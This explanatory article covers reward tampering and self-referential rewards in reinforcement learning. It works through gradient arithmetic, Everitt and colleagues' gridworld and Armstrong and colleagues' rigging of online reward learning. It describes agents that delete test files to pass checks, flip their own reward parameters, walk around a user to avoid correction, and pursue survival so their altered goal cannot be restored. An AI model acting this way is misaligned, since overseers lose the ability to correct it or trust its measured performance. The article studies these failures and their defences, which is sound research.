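# Reward tampering and self-referential reward signals in reinforcement learning

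## How a reward can depend on parameters that training changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Designers use it when behaviour is easier to grade than to specify, as with walking robots, game-playing programs and, in recent years, the language models behind chatbots. In the textbook setting, the reward comes from outside the learner, from the rules of a game or a fixed program, and the learner cannot alter the rule that produces it.

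Many current systems do not meet that condition. In some, the reward comes from a learned model that keeps training during the run. In others, a language model grades its own answers. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to access the file containing its scoring code. These rewards are self-referential, meaning they depend on parameters that the same training run, or the agent's own actions, can change. When a self-referential reward goes up, the behaviour may have improved, or only the scoring may have changed.

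### Policies and policy gradients

The policy is the part of a system that chooses actions. In modern systems it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and usually written θ. In a given situation, called a state s, the policy assigns a probability π_θ(a | s) to each possible action a. A robot's action might be a motor command. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. A full run of states and actions is called a trajectory, τ.

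Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the main training methods for language models from one objective, the average reward over the trajectories that the policy produces:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here E stands for the average and R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory. To raise J, an optimiser needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. Nobody can list all trajectories to compute that directly, but a calculus identity (the log-derivative trick) turns the gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

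∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

In practice, the optimiser runs the policy, records its actions, and shifts θ to make each recorded action more likely, in proportion to the reward that the trajectory earned. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its formula has no term for the workings of the environment because they do not depend on θ.

Raw rewards make a noisy guide. A reward of 0.7 is good news if the policy usually gets 0.4 and bad news if it usually gets 0.9, so most methods use an advantage instead: the reward minus what the policy typically earns from the same state. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate that baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, does without one. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Answer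 i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GRPO runs often draw many more samples per prompt than older methods do, as Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on its peers. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

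This normalisation hides some changes in a scorer. If every score rises by 0.05, the average reward on the training chart also rises by 0.05, but the four advantages stay the same. If scores rise until all four answers earn 1, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no training signal. A change in scoring alters the direction of the policy's updates only when it changes the order of the answers or their relative spacing.

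### Observed reward, hacking and tampering

A program or model, here called the scorer, turns each state into a reward. The reward in state s is written R(s; ψ), where ψ stands for the scorer's parameters, which may be two numbers in a settings file or billions of weights in a network. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same notation with a different letter, distinguishes the observed reward from the intended reward. The observed reward, R(s; ψ), is what the scorer gives with its current parameters. The intended reward, R(s; ψ*), is what it would give if its parameters captured what the designers want. Training uses only the observed reward. Designers would train on the intended reward if they had it as a number, but they rarely do, so researchers approximate it with a check that plays no part in training,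 such as human ratings or a rule-based test.

When the observed reward diverges from the intended one and training pursues the observed one, the result is usually called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies that term to any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, whether the fault lies in the reward signal or in an environment with too few constraints. In 2016 an OpenAI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop through three targets for points and never finish the race. The programmers had written a poor scoring rule, but training did not change it.

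Everitt and colleagues use the narrower term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. They expressly exclude the "gaming" of a reward function, which is what the boat did. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) makes the same distinction between exploiting a misspecified objective and manipulating the reward channel. GenProg, an automatic bug-fixing program, is an example of tampering. Its test compared the program's output with a stored file of correct answers, and GenProg passed by deleting the file. Influencing the scorer's inputs also counts as tampering. For example, a robot that covers its camera changes the s that the scorer receives without changing ψ.

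What counts as reward tampering is partly a human decision. The mathematical description of an environment doesn't mark any part of it as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that someone has to designate that part and state the conditions under which it should track the designers' intentions, and that breaking those conditions counts as tampering only once this has been done.

The definition is even harder to apply when the scorer is trained. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) observe that earlier work describes an agent corrupting a separate reward channel, whereas a model that judges its own images has no separate channel. They therefore distinguish exploiting, in which the policy finds outputs that a fixed scorer overrates, from rewriting, in which the scorer itself changes. Their experiments on an image generator measured the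 two separately. Usage is not settled, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator as one of four levels of reward hacking.

Grading the updated policy's outputs with both the old scorer and the updated one separates the two sources of a rise in average reward. Any gain over the old average under the old scorer comes from a change in behaviour, genuine or exploitative. If the average is higher still under the updated scorer, the additional gain comes from the change in ψ.

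### Four ways the scorer can change

If the scoring code or its settings are part of the environment, an agent may be able to change them through some sequence of actions. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through particular moves in the game, which a capable agent could use to set the score directly. Changing the scorer in this way is the classic case, often called wireheading after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate an electrode in their own brains.

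An agent can also influence the feedback that trains the scorer. Many scorers learn from ratings or corrections that people give while the agent is already operating, and the agent's actions can affect which corrections people give and what they contain. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which always grants the maximum reward. They treat this, and the more ordinary case of avoiding a correction, as feedback tampering.

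The optimiser itself can move ψ, with no action by the agent at all. The REINFORCE formula above has θ in only one place, inside the policy's probabilities, because its derivation takes the reward to be independent of θ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, work out what happens when that assumption fails. With a reward that depends on the trained parameters, the gradient has two terms:

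∇J = E[R · ∇ log π + ∇R]

The first term makes well-rewarded actions more likely, while the second changes the parameters so that the actions already taken score higher. Zhang and colleagues use the second term deliberately. They train language models to grade texts on a numerical scale, and the reward is high when the predicted grade is close to a known correct one. The ∇R term therefore raises the reward by making the predictions more accurate, because training can't change the correct grade. Without such an outside quantity in the reward, the same term can inflate scores without improving the actions.

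In the last case, the policy and scorer share weights. A language model that writes answers and then grades them uses the same parameters for both, so any update that changes its writing can also change its grading. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft-SVeRL* that the measured reward rises if the model answers better, but also if it grades more permissively. They add that a model tends to be overconfident about the answers it produces most easily, so its grading of them is likely to be permissive from the start.

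Self-reference is not a defect in itself. In their 2020 conference paper *Reflexive Reinforcement Learning*, Lyons and Herrmann deliberately use it for an agent that is lost or has no current goal. The reward refers to values that the algorithm itself has constructed, which gives the agent something to learn from until it has a task. One of their conditions is stability, because information fed back into the system can make the values diverge.

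### An example with two actions

The arithmetic of a movable scorer fits in a very small system. A policy chooses between actions A and B. The scorer holds two parameters, ψ_A = 1 and ψ_B = 0, which are simply the rewards for the two actions, and suppose that these starting values are also the intended ones. The policy has a single parameter, a logit θ, and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it picks each action half the time, so the expected reward is

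J = p·ψ_A + (1 − p)·ψ_B = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50

Now let the optimiser take one step of size 0.1 on the scores. The gradient of J with respect to ψ_A is p, and with respect to ψ_B it is 1 − p, so both equal 0.5. Each score rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 1.05 and 0.05. The expected reward is now

0.5 × 1.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.55

The policy still picks each action half the time, and the intended reward is still 0.50.

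If the step is taken on the policy instead, with the scores back at 1 and 0, the gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(ψ_A − ψ_B) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The logit moves to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the probability of A becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.025)), or about 0.506. The expected reward also rises to about 0.506, and this time the intended reward rises with it.

The useless step, which changed the scores, raised the expected reward by 0.05. The useful step, which changed the policy, raised it by about 0.006, or about an eighth as much. That ratio depends on how the policy turns its parameter into a probability. Under any design, though, changing the policy can never raise the expected reward above 1, the score of the better action, while changing the scores can raise it without limit. Ten steps on the scores alone bring it to 1.00 and an eleventh takes it higher, even though the policy still chooses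 at random.

Writers on AI safety would say that this objective contains an incentive to raise the scores. The word describes the objective. A policy made of one logit has no wishes, and the gradient with respect to ψ_A is 0.5 all the same. Everitt and colleagues define their related term, "instrumental goal", causally: an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn increases its observed reward. No belief or desire enters into it. (Their analysis of which agent designs have such goals belongs with the gridworld in which they test them.)

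A trained network may not pursue what it has an incentive to pursue. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes the computations inside a network and that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value the reward signal. Incentives are still informative if he is right, because they identify changes that would increase reward, though not whether training will find them. REINFORCE strengthens only actions that the policy has tried, so an agent that never uses the switch controlling its reward is not trained to use it. Differentiating through the scorer does not require the agent to find the switch first, because the gradient with respect to ψ is available from the first step.

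### Stop-gradients, frozen copies and target copies

A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing how to adjust the parameters. The documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, gives the example of x² at x = 3, where the value is 9 and the derivative is 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the derivative is 0. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives a second example, in which a learning target depends on the same three parameters that the update adjusts. If the gradient passes through the target, the parameters change by −1.2, 1.2 and −1.2. With a stop-gradient on the target, they change by 1.2, 2.4 and −1.2, so the first parameter moves in the opposite direction.

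The two-action system can show the same reversal. Suppose the policy and scorer share one weight w, which starts at 0 and is added to the policy's logit and subtracted from both scores. Without a stop-gradient, the policy term contributes 0.25 to the gradient and the scoring term contributes −1, so the step moves w to −0.075. The policy then picks A only 48.1% of the time, which is worse than before, but the observed reward rises to 0.556. A stop-gradient on the reward removes the scoring term, so w moves to +0.025 and the policy picks A 50.6% of the time. The observed reward falls to 0.481 because both scores have dropped by 0.025.

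That drop also shows that a stop-gradient does not prevent training from changing the scores. No gradient passed through them, but they depend on w, which the policy's update changed. If the design had added w to the scores, the observed reward would have risen to 0.531, with four fifths of the gain coming from the scorer. Chen and Pan make the general point for GRPO, where the reward enters the objective as a stopped advantage. No term in the objective rewards making the judge more lenient, but a judge that shares weights with the policy still changes as a side effect of the policy's update. In their account, this change is harmful only when the judge loses its ability to rank good outputs above bad ones.

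When the judge shares weights with the model being trained, designers can save a frozen copy of the judge's parameters and compute all later rewards from it while the live weights keep changing. Everything used to compute the score has to stay fixed, not only the judge's weights. Chen and Pan also froze the component that feeds images to the judge, and gave the judge the prompt's fixed text instead of the generator's changing internal representation of it.

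A target copy is a compromise: it follows the live parameters with a delay. Some systems copy the live parameters every few hundred or few thousand steps. Others keep an exponential moving average (EMA). If ψ_k denotes the live parameters after step k and c_k the copy's, then

c_k = β·c_(k−1) + (1 − β)·ψ_k

with β a little below 1. At β = 0.99 the copy closes one hundredth of the gap at every step. Short-lived jolts in ψ hardly reach it. A steady drift does: if the live scorer moves by the same amount at each step, the copy ends up moving just as fast, 99 steps behind.

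| How the scorer changes | Stop-gradient | Frozen copy | Target copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on the scorer | No effect | Blocks it only if the agent cannot reach the copy | Delays it at best |
| The agent influences the feedback | No effect | Blocks it, along with honest corrections | Delays it |
| The optimiser differentiates through the scorer | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Policy and scorer share weights | No effect | Blocks it | Delays it |

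The table omits exploiting because exploiting does not require ψ to change. A frozen scorer keeps the errors it had when it was saved, and the policy can still learn to exploit them. The scorer also becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from the kind it scored accurately. If designers refresh the copy to restore its accuracy, each refresh reopens the feedback and shared-weight routes.

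An agent that acts on its scorer is the hardest case for all three devices, because they constrain only the optimiser. Freezing the scorer means that training does not change its saved parameters, but an agent may still be able to overwrite them. Whether it does depends on who can write to the file, or on how the agent evaluates a plan that would change its own reward.

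## A gridworld agent that can change its own reward function

A gridworld is a small board of squares on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Researchers use gridworlds because the whole environment fits in a diagram and a reader can often work out the best strategy by hand. Everitt and colleagues designed one in which the reward function, which scores the agent, is also on the board, and the agent can walk to it and change it.

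The board holds one diamond and two rocks, which the agent moves by pushing. The designers want the diamond in a goal area and the rocks left outside. Two parameters set the reward, ψ_diamond and ψ_rock, and each is either +1 or −1. At every time step t the agent receives

R_t = ψ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + ψ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter has its own square, and the parameter's sign flips when the agent stands there. Another square represents the user. When the agent visits it, both parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The episode starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and the agent can keep it by walking around the user. Everitt and colleagues count both walking around the user and visiting a parameter square as tampering.

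### What each strategy earns

The agent collects reward at every step while the objects are in the goal area, so in a long episode the reward per step matters more than the time spent pushing them. Three strategies are worth comparing.

| Strategy | ψ_diamond, ψ_rock | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set both parameters to +1 and gather everything | +1, +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
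| Avoid the user and gather rocks | −1, +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | +1, −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The strategy that the designers want earns the least. A standard agent, which maximises observed reward, will set both parameters to +1 if it finds the best strategy available. It only has to flip one parameter by stepping on its square, either the diamond parameter if it has avoided the user or the rock parameter if the user has already corrected it. The user's correction therefore doesn't prevent the tampering.

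The whole advantage of tampering comes from changing the reward parameters. Under the original parameters, one diamond and two rocks would earn 2 − 1 = 1 per step, less than the 2 that the rocks earn alone. Flipping the diamond parameter raises the total from 1 to 3.

These totals assume that all three objects fit in the goal area, whose capacity Everitt and colleagues do not state. If it held only two, the agent would gain nothing by flipping the parameter, because any two rewarded objects give a total reward of 2, and the faulty function already gives that for the rocks.

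In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe experiments with a related board where, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are written in words that the agent can push. The reward rule at first correctly rewards collecting diamonds. But the board has more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by pushing the reward word to make rocks count, then collecting them. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to do this. At the time, most agents couldn't hack their rewards this way in most environments, but language-model agents have since edited the programs that score them.

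### Reading the incentive from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse the board with a causal influence diagram, a network of nodes joined by arrows. Round nodes are events, square nodes are the agent's decisions, and diamond nodes are the rewards the agent maximises. A solid arrow means one thing directly influences another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and shows what the agent knows when it decides.

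In the gridworld's diagram, the agent's first action A_1 influences the next state S_2, which determines the reward R_2. This path, A_1 → S_2 → R_2, represents the agent pushing objects around, which is how the designers want it to earn reward. The path A_1 → ψ_2 → R_2 represents tampering, in which the action changes the reward function's parameters ψ_2 and thereby changes the reward.

An agent can influence only what is downstream of its actions, and changing a variable can increase reward only if a reward is downstream of that variable. So if no path runs from an action through ψ to a reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to change ψ, whatever the environment's numerical parameters.

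A path that does exist shows less, because an arrow means only that one quantity can depend on another, not how much or in which direction. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it, but the diagram would look the same. The version of the board with room for only two objects also keeps the arrow from the action to the diamond parameter, yet flipping that parameter earns nothing extra. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1). The table of rewards shows that the agent does have this goal on this board.

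Each missing arrow is an assumption that one thing has no direct effect on another. If that assumption is false, the conclusion that there is no incentive can also be wrong.

### Planning with the current reward function

One way to stop the tampering is to isolate or encrypt the reward function. Everitt and colleagues do not expect that to keep working as agents become more capable, because a capable agent may find a way around most defences. Their alternative leaves the parameters exposed and changes the sum that the agent maximises. At time k, a standard agent that plans ahead looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

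Σ R(S_t; ψ_t), for t from k + 1 to the last step m

This sum scores each future state with the parameters that will be in force when the agent reaches it. A plan that improves the parameters therefore gets credit for the improvement. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent maximises this instead:

Σ R(S_t; ψ_k), over the same steps

Only a subscript has changed, but the agent now scores every future state with the parameters in place when it plans. Those parameters were set before the agent chose its action at time k, so the action cannot affect them. Flipping the diamond parameter and gathering all three objects is worth 3 per step to a standard agent. An agent that scores the same outcome with the original parameters values it at 1 and values gathering only the rocks at 2, so it has no reason to flip any parameter.

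Here the current parameters act as a frozen copy for only one decision. At time k + 1 the agent reads the parameters again and plans with their values at that time. If they have changed, it uses the new values until they change again, whether the user corrected them or one flipped by accident.

This design requires the agent to look up what reward the current function would give in a state it has not reached, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent only needs to receive a number after each step. Everitt and colleagues call this query access. In the gridworld, designers can provide it by giving the agent the rule by which the parameter squares determine the reward. When the reward comes from a person pressing a button, there may be no function to query.

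The experiments used a model-free version, which learned to estimate future outcomes without building a model of its environment. It separately estimated the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area, and the current reward rule determined which estimate it maximised. Neither estimate depends on the rule, so changing the rule cannot increase either one. Everitt and colleagues report that this agent did not tamper. The standard agent collected more reward, but the current-reward agent did much better on the diamond task.

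That test is encouraging but easy in one respect, because the reward splits into two things the agent can count, and a learned reward model with billions of weights has no such split. Everitt and colleagues thought that most model-based algorithms would be relatively easy to convert and that model-free ones might be harder. The analysis also describes an optimal agent for the new sum, and if Turner is right, a trained network may not pursue that sum.

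### Whether the agent plans for its own change of goal

Because the agent rereads the parameters at each step, it can undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, have its reward corrected, and then push them out to make room for diamonds. Decision theorists call such behaviour time-inconsistent because the plan that looks best at one moment stops looking best later, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the rocks.

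Everitt and colleagues distinguish current-reward agents that consider time-inconsistency from those that ignore it. The first kind predicts that its later actions will follow whatever parameters are in force then, but still judges the results by its current ones. The second kind plans as if all its later actions would continue to serve its current parameters.

The difference appears at the first step, when the faulty reward function still gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The table shows each agent's expected long-run reward per step.

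| Plan at the first step | Standard agent | Considers the change | Ignores the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and leave the parameters alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Walk over the user's square | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Avoid the user and flip the diamond parameter | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The agent that considers changes to its reward function predicts that entering the user's square would lead to a correction, after which it would fetch the diamond. Its current function gives a reward of −1 per step for a diamond in the goal area, while it can get 2 by avoiding the user and gathering rocks. It therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks, which prevents the user from correcting its reward function. It also avoids the parameter squares, so it doesn't tamper with the function itself.

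In the diagram, the responsible path is A_1 → ψ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3. The first action changes the parameters, which change the agent's next action, and that action changes a state that the original function scores. Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 2) that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have regarding its reward function is to preserve it.

The agent that ignores the change expects a reward of 2 from every plan, because it assumes that it will gather two rocks whatever happens to the parameters, and they are worth 2 under its current reward function. It gains nothing by avoiding the user or flipping a parameter, so it chooses the shortest route. In the published layout, the user's square is directly below the agent's starting square and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's square. When the agent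 crosses it, the parameters change to their intended values, and at the next step the agent plans again and heads for the diamond. Claim 3 states the general result that an agent of this kind has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, and it requires only two of the three assumptions.

The good outcome on the board depends partly on the layout. An indifferent agent neither resists nor seeks correction. If the user's square were in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks indefinitely. And if a parameter square lay on its shortest route, it would step on that as readily as on the user's square.

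The two designs also differ in the computation they need. An agent that considers the change has to predict future parameters as well as future states. Its algorithm works backwards from the last decision, finding the best action for every combination of state and parameter setting, because each earlier choice depends on what the agent would do later. An agent that ignores the change only needs to compare policies by the states they lead to.

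Everitt and colleagues suggest, based on earlier analyses, that some variants of SARSA may naturally account for changes to the agent's policy and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them. SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, so the effects of an altered policy enter those estimates. Q-learning instead uses the action that currently looks best, whether or not the agent will take it.

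### Three assumptions and how they fail

Claims 2 and 3 depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues state these absences as assumptions and remark that they would be easy to miss without a diagram.

Both claims require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read it and would cooperate only with an agent whose reward function favours cooperation, changing the function would change how they behave. The agent might then find the change worthwhile even when judged by its current reward function.

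The parameters must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. This assumption could fail if the user reacts to a modified reward function and the reaction reveals something useful. An agent that considers future changes might then modify the function just to see the reaction. An agent that ignores changes can avoid this problem because it plans as if its later selves would not observe the later parameters. Claim 3 therefore does not need the assumption.

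Finally, the reward function has to be state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world regardless of the reward parameters at that time. If the gridworld reward included a bonus of 5 for every step on which the diamond parameter is at +1, a current-reward agent of either kind would flip that parameter at once. Judging by a frozen copy of the reward function would not prevent this, because the copy itself rewards the change.

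### Tampering with what the reward function receives

Even when all three assumptions hold, an agent can feed false inputs to a fixed reward function. Everitt and colleagues show this on another version of the board, where the agent and the reward function see only four squares near the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, and the fake stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Planning with the current reward parameters does not help, because the parameters never change.

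Hibbard (2011) proposed one remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions*. As Everitt and colleagues present it, the reward should depend on the agent's belief about the state of the world and not directly on its latest observation. An agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens can still represent the diamond as outside the goal area.

This remedy makes the reward self-referential in a new way, because the beliefs come from a predictive model that may still be training. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function returns the first number, the reward would drop from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed. Further training can cause this without any tampering.

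They propose judging each plan with the current predictive model as well as the current reward function. Another way to preserve the objective is to adjust the reward function whenever the model's representation changes. Neither measure ensures that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly in the first place. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may still find a way to hold beliefs that receive too much reward.

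### Earlier work on self-modifying agents

Everitt and colleagues trace current-reward-function optimisation to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who they say may have been the first to encounter the tampering problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. It performs a rewrite when the searcher finds a proof that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

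Utility in that proof means utility under the current function. The machine can therefore replace its utility function only with one that is provably better by the old one's standards. A function that always returns the maximum would normally fail this test, because the successor would have no reason to keep acting in ways that score well under the old function.

A Gödel machine must skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and some true statements have no proof in its system. The proof test also does not protect the reward input. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs, so a plan to seize control of those inputs could pass the test. He mentions environments in which endlessly repeating a "pleasure center-activating action" yields the most reward. In these environments, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof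 searcher.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that capable systems would tend to behave this way even without Schmidhuber's built-in test. He expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification. A goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to keep its goal unchanged. Omohundro called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The agent that walks around the user in the gridworld behaves as he predicted, while the agent that ignores future changes is an exception because it lacks the foresight he assumed.

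Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau published models of self-modifying and self-deluding agents in 2011, in which some actions can change the agent's own program. Hibbard then proved a version of the preservation argument. He assumes that an agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases expected value, since it has no reason to make the effort for no improvement, and shows that such an agent will not change its utility function.

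In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that Hibbard's proof relies heavily on the rule about strict improvement. The proof shows that an optimal policy without self-modification exists, but one also exists for agents that are indifferent to self-modification and might modify themselves at any time. They wanted a result that covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. In their model, each action includes a free choice of the agent's next policy or next utility function. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but if an agent with unlimited power over itself makes only harmless changes, a less capable one should be safe as well.

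They compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have then, much as the standard agent in the gridworld does. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 in every situation. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Submitting the command at every step achieves that maximum, however well the agent plays chess. In the worst case, such an agent then pursues only its own survival, so that nobody can restore the old function.

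An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all later actions. It corresponds to the gridworld agent that ignores time-inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification makes no difference to the value this agent expects, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts how a modification would change its later actions. It would not submit the chess command, because it foresees that its successor would play badly. Their main theorem is that if the initial policy is optimal for such an agent, every policy it later adopts will act just as well by the initial utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise.

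The 2016 paper concluded that self-modification is harmless only for realistic agents, but in the gridworld the realistic design gathers rocks and the ignorant one completes the task. The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. The 2016 theorem measures performance by the initial utility function and assumes that this function expresses what the designers want. In the gridworld the initial function is wrong, so protecting it preserves the mistake. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, called the two designs self-corruption aware and self-corruption unaware, names they later dropped.

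The 2016 paper listed resistance to correction among the problems of realistic agents, along with a related problem for agents that learn their goals. Daniel Dewey had proposed in 2011 that an agent could learn its utility function through interaction. If that learning replaces the agent's initial utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning.

In their later paper, Everitt and colleagues make the choice depend on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that ignores future changes can make corrections useless because it does not plan for them, even though this design looks safer when the initial function might be wrong. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. After a million diamonds, the user will want no more and will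 try to change the reward function, but it will be too late. An agent that ignores future changes starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards diamonds. To avoid this, an agent would have to take account of what the user will want without gaining a reason to influence it, which is the aim of uninfluenceable learning.

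## Learning the reward function from people while acting on it

The gridworld agents started with a reward function that a user could overwrite. Other agents infer their reward function from people's answers, ratings or corrections. If they earn reward while still learning, they may be able to tamper with that feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies when an agent gains by influencing which reward function it learns.

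The running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice. The parent's answer determines whether the child's reward function is R_B, for becoming a banker, or R_D, for becoming a doctor. Banking is assumed to be easier, so the child can get a reward of 10 under R_B but only 1 under R_D.

### Gaining by choosing whom to ask

A history h is the full record of the agent's actions and observations. A reward-learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) for every complete history. An agent that tries to score well on whichever function it will have learned assigns a policy π the value

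V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

An action can raise this sum by leading to histories that score well under a given R, which is what the designers want. It can also raise it by leading to histories after which the process puts more weight on an R that gives higher reward.

Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing new from the answer, and its only effect is to determine the reward function.

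Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies under both reward functions.

| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Function learned | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

The agent still asks the mother, although asking the father scores higher whichever reward function is right. It gives up a guaranteed point to end up with the function that gives higher rewards.

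### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the reward function it expects to learn. Formally, the average

Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

has to be the same for every policy π, and the same condition has to hold from every point the agent might reach. If some policy changes the average, the process is riggable.

Uninfluenceable learning is a stricter requirement. The right reward function has to depend only on facts about the environment, μ, and the agent's history may serve only as evidence about those facts:

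P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | The process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

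In the middle row, each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the choice of whom to ask doesn't change the expected result. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the career depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the world settles it beforehand.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because evidence cannot shift a belief in a direction known in advance. The converse is only partly true. If the set of possible environments is large enough, Armstrong and colleagues can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the uninfluenceable one may learn strange reward functions. In the middle row, it uses 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D when both parents say "banker" and an even mixture when they disagree.

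An agent with an unriggable learning process can therefore still behave badly. For example, suppose a coin flip decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward functions for a white win and a black win without swapping the colours. Each function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

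### Learning first and acting afterwards

The gain from steering disappears if the designers finish collecting the evidence before the agent takes any action for reward. P(R | h) then has the same value for every history the agent can still bring about, so the formula becomes

V(π) = Σ_R P(R | evidence) · Σ_h P(h | π) · R(h)

The policy now affects only how well the agent scores on each reward function. If someone else has already asked the mother and written down her answer, the child can only try to do well according to that answer.

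The drawback of this order is that if learning stops early, people can no longer use feedback to correct the reward function when the agent discovers an exploit during training. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that, in practice, developers are likely to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the agent's actions influence the next round of feedback. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

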